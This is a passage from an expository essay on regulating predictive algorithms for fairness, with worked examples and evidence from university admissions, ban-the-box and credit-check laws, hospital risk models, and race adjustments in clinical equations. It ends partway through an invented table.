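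This reply defends the theorem, but not the regulators who might apply it. Mittelstadt and colleagues criticize "strict egalitarianism by default", in which developers measure fairness only as a gap between groups and so pursue equality regardless of the harm, without having decided to. A regulator could do the same by writing "equal error rates" into a rule without considering how a developer might comply. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that levelling down can rarely be justified in practice, and that researchers in the field do not currently collect the evidence needed to justify it.

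The objection that the noise hurts one group and helps nobody applies even more strongly to the ban in Example A. Compared with full disclosure, the ban raises group r's error by 20 points, while the noise raises it by 15. Neither reduces group b's error, and the ban doesn't even close the gap between the groups. People may still find the ban more acceptable, because withholding a fact seems less objectionable than deliberately sending a wrong recommendation. But a critic who rejects the noise on the basis of this objection cannot defend the ban on grounds of equality.

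As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose "levelling up" through minimum rate constraints, which set a standard the model must meet for every group. Suppose the hospital must treat at least 70 percent of the patients in each group who need treatment. With full disclosure, it treats 70 percent of these patients in group b but none in group r. To comply, it can keep treating group b as before and treat 70 percent of the group r patients who have the symptom. The errors become (0.29, 0.30).

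This is almost the same pair that the regulator reaches by adding noise. The minimum rate levels group r down in terms of total error, which rises from 0.15 to 0.29, but levels it up in terms of the share of sick patients who get treatment, which rises from 0 to 70 percent. So we need to know which mistakes matter most to the people affected before we call a policy levelling down. Where a missed case is much worse than an unnecessary treatment, a loss that counts them equally can make a beneficial change look purely harmful.

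### When the regulator chooses the model

The case for a ban is much weaker when the regulator, or someone with the same aims, chooses the model and can ignore any input that doesn't help. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that when the aim is to limit the difference between the groups' acceptance rates, the most accurate decisions come from estimating each person's chance of success using all the inputs, including the protected attribute, and then applying a different cut-off to each group.

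Suppose four men have chances of 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3 of doing a job well, and four women have chances of 0.8, 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. An employer who cares only about accuracy hires everyone above 0.5, which is three men and one woman. If the employer must hire equal numbers of men and women, the most accurate choice is to hire the woman at 0.45 and turn down the man at 0.6. They are the people closest to the 0.5 cut-off in each group, and switching them lowers the expected number of correct decisions by only 0.3. Hiring three of each would lower it by 0.5, and hiring one of each by 0.6. The best solution therefore uses different cut-offs for men and women, such as 0.65 and 0.4.

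Lipton and colleagues compare separate cut-offs for each group with methods that use the attribute to train a model but not to score people, which a prediction ban allows. They prove that, for the same acceptance rates in each group, such a model is never more accurate than separate cut-offs, and is equally accurate only if it makes the same decisions.

In their simulated hiring data, past employers hired on work experience alone, and women had less of it on average. A model was trained to hire men and women at similar rates but couldn't use sex when scoring applicants, so it gave weight to hair length, which had nothing to do with the job. This brought the hiring rates close together, but it helped some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the original model would have hired. Separate cut-offs for men and women avoid this problem, because they always select the people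 with the best chances within each group.

If the permitted inputs reveal the attribute exactly, a flexible model can still apply a separate cut-off to each group. Lipton and colleagues add that such methods give developers an incentive to collect inputs that predict sex and nothing else, because these inputs let a model satisfy the equality constraint with less loss of accuracy.

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, reach a similar conclusion for a planner with limited places who gives extra weight to good outcomes in a disadvantaged group. The planner's predictions use every available input, including group membership, and the concern for equity affects only the cut-offs. If success in the disadvantaged group counts 1.25 times as much and the cut-off for everyone else is 0.60, the cut-off for the disadvantaged group is 0.48. Rambachan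 and colleagues call this "equity irrelevance", because the planner's concern for equity never changes how the predictive model is built.

The result still holds when the data are biased. Suppose an employer wants productive workers but has only performance reviews, and managers review one group too harshly. The planner should still predict the reviews as accurately as possible, then correct the predictions using what is known about the bias. The reviews are worthless only if the planner believes they contain no information about productivity. To make the correction, the planner must estimate the size of the bias, and a wrong estimate will lead to the wrong cut-offs.

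A developer who shares the regulator's concern for equality is in much the same position as this planner, so a ban can backfire. Liang and colleagues mention earlier models by Lundberg and by Chan and Eyster in which banning the use of group identity in admissions can lead organisations to rely on proxies. The result can be less efficient and less equal than openly using group identity.

Rambachan and colleagues also consider private firms, some of which want to discriminate. If people make the decisions, the regulator faces a trade-off, because each added input may improve predictions but may also help a prejudiced firm screen out the disadvantaged group. The best rules resemble existing law in limiting both disparate treatment and disparate impact. If firms use algorithms and must disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can check which inputs predict the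 outcome and require all firms with the same prediction problem to apply the same rule. It is then best to allow every predictive input, and no discrimination remains.

This result is about allowing proxies, so it gives little guidance on whether to ban the protected attribute itself. The model of private firms assumes that members of different groups with the same other characteristics have the same average outcome, so group membership has no predictive value once a firm can use all those characteristics. The regulator in that model also wants only to prevent discrimination and has no further concern for equality. A regulator who wants equal errors but cannot dictate the decision rule must still choose between a ban, full disclosure and noise.

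## When other inputs are restricted: test scores, criminal records and credit checks

Regulators also ban inputs that are not protected attributes. The University of California does not consider SAT scores in freshman admissions, and many American states and cities limit what employers may ask about criminal records or credit history. The effect of such a ban depends on who can see the protected attribute, so banning one input can change the case for banning another.

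In Example B, suppose the regulator must decide whether to let the hospital use the test, which is much more accurate for group r. The errors for groups r and b are (0.5, 0.5) without the test and (0, 0.4) with it. Revealing the results of only half the patients would give (0.25, 0.45). Each additional result revealed widens the gap, because it helps group r five times as much as group b. An equality-seeking regulator who cannot use the attribute therefore withholds the test altogether.

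If the attribute is available, the same regulator keeps the test and adds noise to group r's results to reach (0.4, 0.4). This outcome is just as equal and leaves both groups better off.

### When deleting an input is worse for every regulator

Liang and colleagues generalise this example in Proposition 8 of their preprint, using a condition they call decision-relevance. An extra input is decision-relevant if, in each group, there is some record for which one value of the input makes "yes" strictly better and another makes "no" strictly better. For example, an admission test is decision-relevant if each group includes applicants with the same grades whom the university should admit if they score high and reject if they score low.

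According to the proposition, if the regulator can use the sensitive attribute, removing a decision-relevant input is worse for every regulator who accepts the dominance rule. For each pair of errors on the frontier without the input, the regulator can use the input to reach a pair that dominates it.

The proof uses the fact that a decision-relevant input reduces the lowest possible error in both groups when the model can treat them separately. The regulator can therefore take any pair of errors on the old frontier and lower both by the same small amount. The gap between them stays the same, so the new pair dominates the old one. An accuracy-minded developer also prefers the new pair, so it lies within the developer's limit whenever the old pair did. (Liang and colleagues also assume that both groups' best points lie within that limit, but that assumption isn't necessary here.) Without the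 attribute, the regulator in Example B cannot lower both errors equally, because the test always helps group r more.

The input has to matter in both groups. If the test in Example B were no better than a coin toss for group b, that group's error would be 0.5 whatever the hospital did. A regulator who wanted equal errors would then get (0.5, 0.5) with or without the test, and would lose nothing by banning it.

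The regulator must also be able to alter the input. If it could only reveal the test in full or delete it, an equality-seeking regulator would still delete it, even with the attribute available, because deletion gives (0.5, 0.5), which has no gap, while full disclosure gives (0, 0.4), a gap of 0.4.

The condition is different in the abstract of the published article, where Liang and colleagues extend their claim about banning group identity to "other informative inputs". They still require that inputs are not group-skewed, but they do not require access to group identity. For a ban on a test, the no-skew condition presumably applies to the inputs with the test included. In Example B without the test, both groups have an error of 0.5 and there is no skew, yet an equality-seeking regulator wants to keep the test out. With the test, the inputs are r-skewed.

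On that reading, the published claim follows from the main theorem. If the inputs including the test are balanced, the frontier is the ordinary Pareto frontier. Any pair from which the test can lower one group's error without raising the other's is then off the frontier and dominated by another pair. The two versions therefore describe different situations in which a ban is a mistake. In one the regulator can use the attribute, and in the other the inputs are already balanced.

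### Why a ban on race can lead a university to drop tests

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the US Supreme Court severely limited the use of race in university admissions. Liang and colleagues argue that such a ban can give a university a reason to drop admission tests. In their model, the university's leaders are the regulator and its admissions office is the developer. They conclude that test scores are decision-relevant, citing a 2020 report by the University of California's faculty senate. The report found that scores predict success at university even after taking school grades into account, and do so in every demographic group it examined.

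If so, leaders who can use race never have a reason to delete the scores. Those who care most about equality can give the admissions office exact scores for the disadvantaged group and noisier ones for the advantaged group. Before the university went test-blind, Berkeley did something loosely similar when it used scores partly to find applicants from disadvantaged backgrounds who would otherwise have been ineligible. If leaders can't use race, those who care enough about equality may prefer no scores at all.

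Chan and Eyster (2000) make an older argument that doesn't depend on a conflict between leaders and admissions staff. *Does Banning Affirmative Action Harm College Student Quality?*, a working paper they published in 2003 under a slightly different title, studies an admissions office that cares about both the quality and the diversity of its students. If the office can use group membership, it picks the best-qualified candidates from each group. If it can't, it generally picks partly at random, because a strict ranking by qualifications would admit too few people from the group with lower average qualifications.

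In a hypothetical example, a university has 80 places and 100 applicants from each of two groups. Sixty majority applicants and 20 minority applicants have high scores. The university wants to admit 30 minority students. If it can see applicants' groups, it can admit all 20 high-scoring minority applicants, ten other minority applicants and 50 high-scoring majority applicants, so 70 of its 80 students have high scores. If it sees only scores and chooses at random among applicants with the same score level, it has to admit 56 high scorers and 24 low scorers to average 30 minority students. It then turns away 24 high scorers, including an average of six from the minority.

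An office facing this drawback accepts less diversity. Chan and Eyster find that a ban always reduces diversity and may lower average quality, and that a partial ban may raise average quality more than a total ban does.

Their model explains why a university would give tests less weight, but not why it would refuse to look at them, since it could see the scores and ignore them. In *Test-Optional Admissions*, Dessein, Frankel and Kartik (2023) attribute the refusal to social pressure. In their model, a college is worse off whenever the public, given the same information, would have decided differently. Suppose a college wants to admit good fencers whatever their scores, and the public objects to those with low scores. If no fencer submits a score, the public can judge them only by their average score. If that average is acceptable, the college can admit all of them without objection, even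 though the public knows that some have low scores.

*Supplementary Appendices for Test-Optional Admissions* (2025) models how a ban on considering race affects such a college. Scores are either high or low, and a high score is worth 1 to both the college and the public. The college also gives a bonus of β, which the public does not want, to members of a favoured group that has fewer high scorers. If the college can see who belongs to the group, it prefers to see scores too.

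When a ban hides the group, a low score becomes evidence of membership. Let Δ be the share of low scorers who belong to the group minus the share of high scorers who do. A high score is now worth only 1 − βΔ to the college, which Dessein and colleagues assume is still positive. The college prefers not to see scores if and only if

(1 + δ)(2βΔ − 1) ≥ (βΔ)²,

where δ measures how much it minds public disagreement. This can hold only if βΔ is above one half. So the college drops the test only if the ban has reduced the value of a high score by more than half in its eyes.

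Suppose half the applicants belong to the favoured group, and 20 percent of that group have high scores, compared with 80 percent of the others. Then Δ is 0.6. With a bonus of 1.25, a high score is worth only 0.25 to the college, and it goes test-blind if δ is at least 0.125. If the shares of high scorers were 40 and 60 percent, Δ would be 0.2, and the college would consider dropping the test only if it valued group membership more than two and a half times as much as a high score. In the model, therefore, a college has a strong reason to drop tests only where the score gap or its preference for diversity is large.

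In this model, the public wants the college to ignore race and use test scores. It may not fully get either, because a ban on considering race can lead the college to stop using scores. If the college is sensitive enough to public opinion, the public would have been better off letting it consider race.

A college that favours applicants whose relatives attended, but may not ask about relatives, would instead want to give test scores more weight if those applicants tend to have higher scores. They may do so. In the Harvard class entering in 2023, such students had SAT scores about 28 points higher on average, according to a student newspaper figure that Dessein and colleagues cite.

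### What universities have done since the ruling

So far, the universities most like those in these models have mostly moved back towards tests. *College Admissions Testing is Returning to Mixed Reactions* (Weldon, 2026) reports that Columbia will be the last Ivy League university to restore its testing requirement, for the 2027–28 admissions cycle, so Harvard, the defendant in the 2023 case, has already restored its own. Dartmouth, Yale and MIT argue that scores help them find talented students at underfunded schools.

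Most colleges have not followed. *Overwhelming Majority of U.S. Colleges and Universities Remain ACT/SAT-Optional or Free* (2026), a count by FairTest, an advocacy group that opposes test requirements, found that 161 of 2,182 four-year colleges will require scores for entry in autumn 2027, one more than the year before. Eight of the 12 "Ivy Plus" universities will require them.

This pattern does not refute the theory, which is about how a ban on considering race affects the value a college places on tests when nothing else changes, because other things have changed too. Dessein and colleagues suggest that social pressure may have weakened, or that colleges such as Dartmouth learned from their own data that scores were more useful than they had thought. FairTest points to pressure from the federal government, which has demanded admissions data on test scores, grades, race and gender.

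The University of California fits the theory better, but it kept its test requirement until the pandemic, even though state law had barred it from considering race since the 1990s. In 2020, its own task force advised keeping the tests, according to *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026). The ban on considering race may have made the tests easier to give up, but for more than two decades it was not enough by itself to end the requirement.

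The share of admitted students from underrepresented minorities has since risen, from 22 percent in 2019 to 26 percent in 2025 at UCLA and from 20 to 26 percent at Berkeley, according to figures that the economist Jesse Rothstein gave the university's governing board in November 2026. *UC Regents hear research on standardized testing requirements, diversity* (Daily Bruin, 2026) describes the meeting. This comparison cannot show how much of the rise is due to dropping the tests, because the mix of applicants may also have changed.

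The evidence on student quality is mixed. The task force had warned that retention and first-year grades could fall, but Zinshteyn reports that both have risen, as have graduation rates. More lenient marking could also explain the higher grades. About 3,000 current and former professors have signed letters asking for the tests back, many of them because students arrive with weak mathematics or writing. The faculty senate has until June 2027 to make a recommendation.

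This dispute is about what the tests measure. Rothstein told the board that the SAT is predictive because it measures students' background, which would make it largely a proxy. John Friedman, another economist, replied that the score gaps reflect unequal schools, not a bias in the test. In Friedman's data from elite private universities, students with good school grades but low scores were more likely to struggle. This suggests that scores could change the best decision for some applicants, though not necessarily in every group or at a large public university.

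### Hiding criminal records from employers

"Ban-the-box" laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on the application form, though employers can usually check later in the hiring process. The laws are meant to help people with records get a first interview. Because Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to have criminal records, supporters also hoped the laws would narrow racial gaps in hiring. But the laws do not hide applicants' race, which recruiters can often infer from names.

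Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer calls back every applicant whose chance of having a criminal record is below 20 percent. Of 100 white applicants, 10 have a record, and of 100 Black applicants, 25 do. The applicants are otherwise alike.

| What the employer sees | White applicants called back | Black applicants called back |
|---|---|---|
| Record and race | 90 | 75 |
| Race only | 100 | 0 |
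| Neither | 100 | 100 |

Without the record, the employer uses the average for each group, which economists call statistical discrimination. The 75 Black applicants without a record lose their callbacks, the 25 with one gain nothing, and only the ten white applicants with a record benefit. If the employer can't see race either, it must use the average for all applicants, 17.5 percent, and it calls everybody. So the same ban on records can remove a racial gap or create a large one, depending on whether the employer can tell who is Black.

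For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect. They varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name suggested that he was Black or white. Among employers that asked about criminal records, applicants without a conviction got 63 percent more callbacks. White applicants to these employers got 7 percent more callbacks than similar Black applicants before the laws, and 43 percent more after the employers removed the question.

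Employers may also be wrong about the group averages. Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2026), in *Misperception and Informativeness in Statistical Discrimination*, cite Agan and Starr for evidence that employers misjudge racial differences in conviction rates. In their theoretical model, better information about individuals reduces the influence of such mistakes. Suppose a productive worker is worth 1 and an unproductive one 0, and 80 percent of a group's workers are productive, but employers believe that only 60 percent are. Employers who know nothing about individuals pay each member of the group 0.6. If they can see who is productive, average pay rises to 0.8. The same information would lower the average pay of a group that employers overrate. Escudé and colleagues also show that more information can widen pay gaps, so hiding an input does not always widen them.

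Agan and Starr measured callbacks, but studies of actual employment have mixed results. Doleac and Hansen (2020), in *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"*, used differences in when places adopted these laws to estimate that the laws reduced employment among young Black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Burton and Wasser, in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in the list of laws and got a similar estimate from the same survey, but found no significant effect in a much larger survey. Craigie (2020), in *Ban the Box, Convictions, and Public Employment*, found that the laws raised the chance of public employment for people with convictions by about 30 percent, with no sign of harm to young minority men.

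The experiment is therefore good evidence that some employers judge applicants by race when they cannot see criminal records. It is much less certain that the laws reduced Black employment overall. An applicant who gets fewer callbacks may still find work by applying to more employers, and public employers may behave differently from private ones.

### Bans on credit checks

Several American states have limited employers' use of credit reports, partly because Black applicants have lower credit scores on average. Bartik and Nelson, in *Deleting a Signal*, compared job seekers in states with and without such bans, before and after the bans began. They estimate that the bans reduced the rate at which Black job seekers found work by about 3 percentage points. Black workers hired under the bans were also about 4 points more likely to lose their new jobs involuntarily, which suggests that employers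 matched them to jobs less well.

Bartik and Nelson argue that this depends on how much the other inputs reveal. Interviews and other screening methods seem to be noisier for Black than for white applicants, so employers lose more of what they know about Black applicants when they can't see credit reports. Black applicants with good reports lose their best way to stand out. In the terms used for Example B, the ban removes an input that partly offset the skew in the others. Average credit scores alone cannot explain the result, since Black applicants have lower scores on average and hiding the scores should help them.

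Ballance, Clifford and Shoag (2020), in *No More Credit Score*, found that after bans on employer credit checks, employment rose in the neighbourhoods with the lowest credit scores, as supporters had hoped. But employers also began to ask for more education and experience, and outcomes got relatively worse for Black workers and for people under 22. A regulator who bans an input may therefore have to watch which other inputs become more important.

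### How these cases differ from the theory

Proposition 8 does not apply directly to either kind of hiring ban, because it concerns a regulator who can use the sensitive attribute to alter the inputs separately for each group. Here the regulator removes the same input for everyone, and the employer can see or guess the attribute. Recruiters may also have mistaken beliefs, whereas the developer in the theory knows the true population. Ban-the-box laws only delay the question, so an employer can still reject an applicant later because of a criminal record.

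These differences matter when employers replace recruiters with software. A screening model that receives neither names nor good proxies for race is like the employer in the last row of the table, so hiding criminal records from it could narrow the gap in callbacks. But if schools, addresses and earlier jobs reveal an applicant's race, the model can estimate how likely the applicant is to have a record almost as well as a recruiter who sees the name, and the result will be closer to the one in the row above.

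## Evidence from medicine and tests for group-skewed inputs

Several of the results so far depend on whether a set of inputs is balanced or skewed. This is determined by how the inputs relate to the outcome in each group, so a regulator cannot tell from a list of the variables and has to estimate it from past records that include both the outcome and each person's group. Liang and colleagues made this estimate with two sets of hospital records.

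### Estimating the two best points

The method follows from the definition of skew:

1. Split the records at random into a training set and a test set.
2. Fit one model to group r's training records alone and another to group b's, each time looking for the lowest error.
3. Apply both models to everybody in the test set, and measure each group's error under each model.

This gives two pairs of group errors, which estimate the groups' best points. The inputs look skewed if the same group has the lower error in both pairs.

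The third step needs fresh records because a flexible model partly memorises its training data. If tested on the training records, each group's model would look better for that group than it is, which could make skewed inputs look balanced.

The first data set comes from a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues of a hospital programme for patients with complex needs. It covers 48,784 patients, 43,202 White and 5,582 Black. The 149 inputs describe demographics, chronic illnesses, past costs, test results and medication, but not race. The model predicts which patients will have more than six active chronic illnesses in the following year. The second, from a 2014 study by Strack and colleagues, has 101,766 records of hospital care for people with diabetes. Here the groups are women and men, and the model uses 25 inputs to predict who will return to hospital.

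Liang and colleagues used random forests and tested them on each fifth of the data in turn. Every wrong prediction has a loss of 1.

| Data | Model fitted to | Group errors | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High health needs (Black, White) | Black patients | (0.042, 0.019) | 0.023 |
| High health needs (Black, White) | White patients | (0.049, 0.018) | 0.031 |
| Diabetes (women, men) | Women | (0.393, 0.394) | 0.001 |
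| Diabetes (women, men) | Men | (0.393, 0.393) | 0 |

In the first data set, White patients have the lower error even under the model that is best for Black patients, so the inputs look skewed. In the second, the two groups' errors are almost the same under either model.

### Ruling out chance

Checking the model that is best for Black patients is enough to confirm the skew. If White patients have the lower error under that model, they also have the lower error under their own best model, because switching to their best model cannot raise the White error or lower the Black error. The null hypothesis is therefore that the White error is at least as high as the Black error under the model best for Black patients.

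Liang and colleagues split the data five times, using two thirds for training each time, and calculated a p-value for each split. The median p-value was below 0.0001. A rough calculation shows why it is so low. A third of the Black patients is about 1,860 people, so an error rate near 4 percent has a standard error of about half a percentage point. The 2.3-point gap is nearly five times that standard error.

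They reject the null hypothesis at the 5 percent level only if the median p-value across splits is below 2.5 percent. If the null hypothesis is true, on average at most 2.5 percent of splits should produce a p-value that low. The chance that at least half of the splits do so is therefore at most 5 percent, even though the splits share data and their results are related.

The diabetes data need another test because both points lie so close to the line where the errors are equal that no realistic sample could show which side they are on. Liang and colleagues tested whether the errors for women and men were within one percentage point of each other under both models. The median p-value was below 0.0001 for linear models and 0.0437 for random forests. The random forest result is good enough at the 10 percent level but not at 5 percent. The inputs are thus approximately balanced, but not strictly,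 so the theorem that banning the protected attribute is worse for every regulator does not apply.

### What the hospital data mean for a regulator

When inputs are group-skewed, equality can require more mistakes about both groups. To see how much of the frontier in the first data set involves this conflict, Liang and colleagues estimated the frontier for linear models by minimising weighted sums of the two groups' errors for many different weights. The points with the lowest error for each group were so close together that, along most of the frontier, moving towards equality raised both errors. In the diabetes data, accuracy and equality hardly conflicted.

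However, the test of whether the best points are close together is loose. It rules out only differences of a full percentage point, which is more than half of the White patients' error rate. With random forests, moving from the model best for Black patients to the one best for White patients raises the error rate for Black patients from 0.042 to 0.049, an increase of a sixth. A hospital's choice between the two models could matter to its Black patients even if they count as nearly the same under the test.

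Despite the skew, the inputs improve predictions for Black patients. Predicting that nobody has high needs gives errors of about 0.06 for Black patients and 0.02 for White patients, a gap of 0.04. Using the inputs reduces both errors and the gap. Liang and colleagues think the pattern fits inputs that predict the outcome better for White patients, though they had too few patients with the same record to test this directly. A simpler explanation probably accounts for much of the pattern. High needs are about three times as common among Black patients, so a model that rarely predicts high needs will make more mistakes for them.

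These figures also show why a regulator cannot reach equal errors here by controlling inputs alone. The Black error can't go below 0.042, so if both groups had equal errors, the hospital's average error would also be at least 0.042. That is far above the roughly 0.025 it would get by predicting "no" for everybody.

Liang and colleagues then allowed a separate linear model for each group, which has the same effect as adding the protected attribute. A utilitarian regulator gained almost nothing, because the lowest possible errors barely changed. A regulator concerned only with the gap gained nothing, because a single model could already close it. Regulators who gave some weight to both error and the gap gained the most, because with separate models, narrowing the gap adds mistakes only in the better-off group.

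A regulator who seeks equality and breaks ties by total error should also gain, as in Example B, because the errors can be equal at a lower level. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern of gains in the diabetes data, but they do not expect it to hold everywhere, and only the first data set is about race.

### A fairer model from the same inputs

A hospital faces the conflict that the frontier describes only if its model is already on the frontier. In *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms*, Auerbach, Liang and colleagues (2024) tested whether the commercial algorithm that the hospital used was on it. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital automatically enrolled patients with the top 3 percent of scores in its care programme.

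They measured accuracy by counting enrolled patients' active chronic illnesses in the next year. A higher count is better because the programme is meant for the sickest patients. They measured unfairness by the gap in this count between Black and White enrolled patients, since a higher count for Black patients suggests that they had to be sicker to get a place.

The test again uses random splits. On one half of the data, the analyst searches for a better model. On the other half, the analyst checks whether it is more accurate for Black patients, more accurate for White patients and more equal. All three improvements must be statistically significant, so the p-value for the whole test is the largest of the three. These are the averages over seven splits, with a random forest as the new model:

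| Model | Illnesses per enrolled Black patient | Illnesses per enrolled White patient | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's algorithm | 6.5 | 5.1 | 1.4 |
| New model | 7.6 | 7.4 | 0.25 |

The median p-value was 0.0001. The average gap fell by about 82 percent. At the 5 percent significance level, Auerbach and colleagues could establish a reduction of up to 64 percent without loss of accuracy. They could also establish accuracy gains of up to 9 percent without a larger gap.

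Like the hospital's algorithm, the new model did not use race. It used the same inputs but predicted how many illnesses patients would have instead of how much they would cost. Excluding race had not prevented the gap, but changing the prediction target removed most of it without any additional inputs. A regulator who checked only the list of inputs would have missed the cause.

The result depends on the hospital's goal. When Auerbach and colleagues measured accuracy by enrolled patients' costs instead of their illnesses, they could not show that a better model existed. A hospital that really wanted to find expensive patients could therefore defend its algorithm more easily than one that wanted to find sick ones.

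Failing to find an improvement is also weak evidence that none exists, because the analyst may have had too little data or searched badly. Success is easier to interpret, because any model that passes the test on fresh data shows that an improvement exists, however crude the method that found it. An analyst who wants to discredit an algorithm could still keep splitting the data until one split gives the desired result. Reporting the median p-value over several splits makes this harder. In a benchmark case where the p-values are independent, seven splits are enough to make the procedure more resistant to manipulation than a single split.

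### Testing whether a ban is a mistake

Molinari and Liu turn the theorem about bans on the protected attribute into a test. They take the difference between the two groups' errors at group r's best point, take the same difference at group b's best point, and multiply the two:

(e(r) − e(b) at group r's best point) × (e(r) − e(b) at group b's best point)

If the inputs are strictly balanced, the two differences have opposite signs, so their product is negative. In Example A the product is (0.15 − 0.50) × (0.35 − 0.30), or about −0.018. In the data on high health needs it is 0.023 × 0.031, which is positive. If the estimated product is far enough below zero to rule out chance, the regulator can conclude that the inputs are strictly balanced.

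Molinari and Liu write that a policymaker should then never ban the attribute, but the theorem supports this only for a regulator who can use the attribute to garble the inputs. A positive or uncertain result does not favour a ban either.

Molinari and Liu's method covers the whole frontier, whereas Auerbach and colleagues test one model at a time. Molinari and Liu estimate how far the feasible set extends in every direction on the graph of group errors. These distances describe the set completely because it is convex. They can then test whether an existing model is on the frontier and estimate how far it is from the most equal point. In a revised version of the paper, they apply the method to hospital care management and find alternative models that improve both accuracy and fairness. Auerbach and colleagues' approach is easier to use when the law or the hospital's capacity restricts which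 models are allowed.

Sampling error also affects the model a hospital builds after the regulator has decided what to allow. Fallah and colleagues show that estimation can raise one group's error while lowering the other's, even if total error barely changes. A hospital may aim for one point on the frontier and get a model that treats the groups quite differently than it intended. Their bound on this deviation shrinks with the square root of each group's sample size, so halving it takes about four times as many records. The data on high health needs have almost eight White patients for every Black patient, so estimates for Black patients are much less certain.

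Medical records can have the same gap as lending records, because some outcomes are known only for patients who receive treatment or stay in follow-up. If the missing patients are no sicker than others with the same record, Liu and colleagues can correct for the gap by giving more weight to patients with known outcomes who resemble the missing ones. For example, if half of the patients with a certain record drop out, each one who remains counts twice.

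### The dispute over race in clinical equations

The hospital's algorithm did not use race, but for many years other clinical formulas did. Most American laboratories estimated kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood, using a 2009 equation that multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Patients generally needed an estimate of 20 or less to start accumulating time on the transplant waiting list. A Black patient whose estimate would otherwise have been 18 got about 21, and so generally could not start accumulating time yet.

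Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones (2020) collected such formulas in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One heart failure score added three points for patients who were not Black, which made Black patients appear to be at lower risk and could direct care away from them. Vyas and colleagues argued that many of these corrections had weak evidence behind them or lacked a plausible mechanism. They added that race is a poor proxy for genetic differences, and that a correction may build the effects of past discrimination into future care.

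In *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions*, Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani (2023) defend using race as an input. If patients of different races with the same record face different risks, a clinician who ignores race will make worse decisions for some of them. Liang and colleagues describe the two sides as utilitarians, who usually favour using race, and people concerned with inequality, who usually favour leaving it out. They place the argument by Manski and colleagues among results for a decision-maker who controls the model and so can't be worse off with more information. That setting fits a doctor who wants what the patient wants, but it fits less well when a hospital is rationing places or saving money.

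The kidney equation shows what each side has at stake. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker et al., 2021) compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. The figures are median errors in millilitres per minute, adjusted for body size.

| Creatinine equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
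| 2009, race multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Deleting the multiplier from the old equation made estimates for Black patients much too low and left other patients' estimates unchanged. Refitting the equation spread the error over both groups. The refitted equation's errors are about as large as the old one's for Black patients and much larger for everyone else. By that measure it levels down, meaning that it narrows the gap between the groups by making estimates worse for the group that had the better ones.

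But the direction of the error matters more here than its size. An estimate that is too high delays a referral or a place on the waiting list, while one that is too low can lead a doctor to reduce or withhold a drug. For Black patients, the new equation replaces the first risk with the second, so anyone who thinks late transplants are the greater harm can reasonably prefer it. Measuring a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduces the conflict. Inker and colleagues found that adding it made a race-free equation more accurate and the differences between the groups smaller.

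In 2021, a joint task force of American kidney specialists recommended the new equation. The national transplant network then barred race-based estimates and, from 2023, required hospitals to correct the waiting times of Black patients whom the old formula had delayed. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that more than 14,000 patients had received credit for an average of two more years of waiting time.

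The American Thoracic Society followed in 2023, recommending a single reference standard for lung function in place of separate ones by race. *Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that the change could reclassify breathing impairment for 12.5 million Americans. Yearly disability payments could rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by $0.5 billion for White veterans. Yet the old and new equations predicted symptoms and deaths about equally well. As in the lending audit, a measure of overall accuracy did not show large effects on how benefits are distributed.

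The American Heart Association's PREVENT equations for heart risk, published in 2023, also leave out race, and the 2025 American blood pressure guideline uses them. So the main American equations for kidney function, lung function and heart risk have all dropped race since 2021, and the case for keeping it now comes mostly from models that predict who will get a disease.

The strongest medical example involves poor data. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race Adjustments in Clinical Algorithms Can Help Correct for Racial Disparities in Data Quality*, studied 77,836 adults with no history of colorectal cancer. Family history of the disease, a standard warning sign, predicted cancer less well for Black participants, probably because it was recorded less reliably for them. A model without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved predictions for them and raised their share of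 the people flagged as high-risk, which could give more of them access to screening. Leaving race out of this model would harm the group that critics of race adjustment want to protect.

Such corrections may bring patients only small gains. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity in Estimating Disease Risk* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025), led by the same researcher as the lending audit, examined heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. Models without race misjudged the risk of some groups, but adding race did not change the recommended decision for most people. The people whose recommendation did change were close to the decision threshold, where the choice matters least.

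For example, suppose that screening is worthwhile for anyone whose risk is above 1 percent, which means that finding a case is worth 100 times the cost of a screening. A patient's true risk is 0.9 percent, but the model without race puts it at 1.1 percent and recommends screening. The expected benefit of screening this patient is 0.9 times the cost, so the mistake wastes only a tenth of the cost of one screening. Small losses can still add up over millions of patients, and the argument fails when the error is large. It also has little bearing on the kidney equation, where a fixed threshold determined when a patient's years of waiting began to count.

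### When adding a group attribute makes predictions worse

If a developer can fit any model and knows the true population, adding a group attribute never raises the lowest error that a model can reach for a group. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2023) study what happens when those assumptions don't hold. They propose that a model that asks for a group attribute should be at least as accurate for every group as one that doesn't, and that nobody should get better predictions by misreporting their group. They find clinical models that violate these conditions, even though the attribute improves accuracy overall.

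One cause is a model that is too simple. In the following invented example, a hospital predicts who is ill among four groups of 100 patients each. Without sex and age, it has to make the same prediction for everybody, and the best one is "healthy". With sex and age, its model adds points for being a woman and for being older, and predicts illness if the total is high enough.

| Group | Patients who are ill | Mistakes without sex and age | Mistakes with sex and age |
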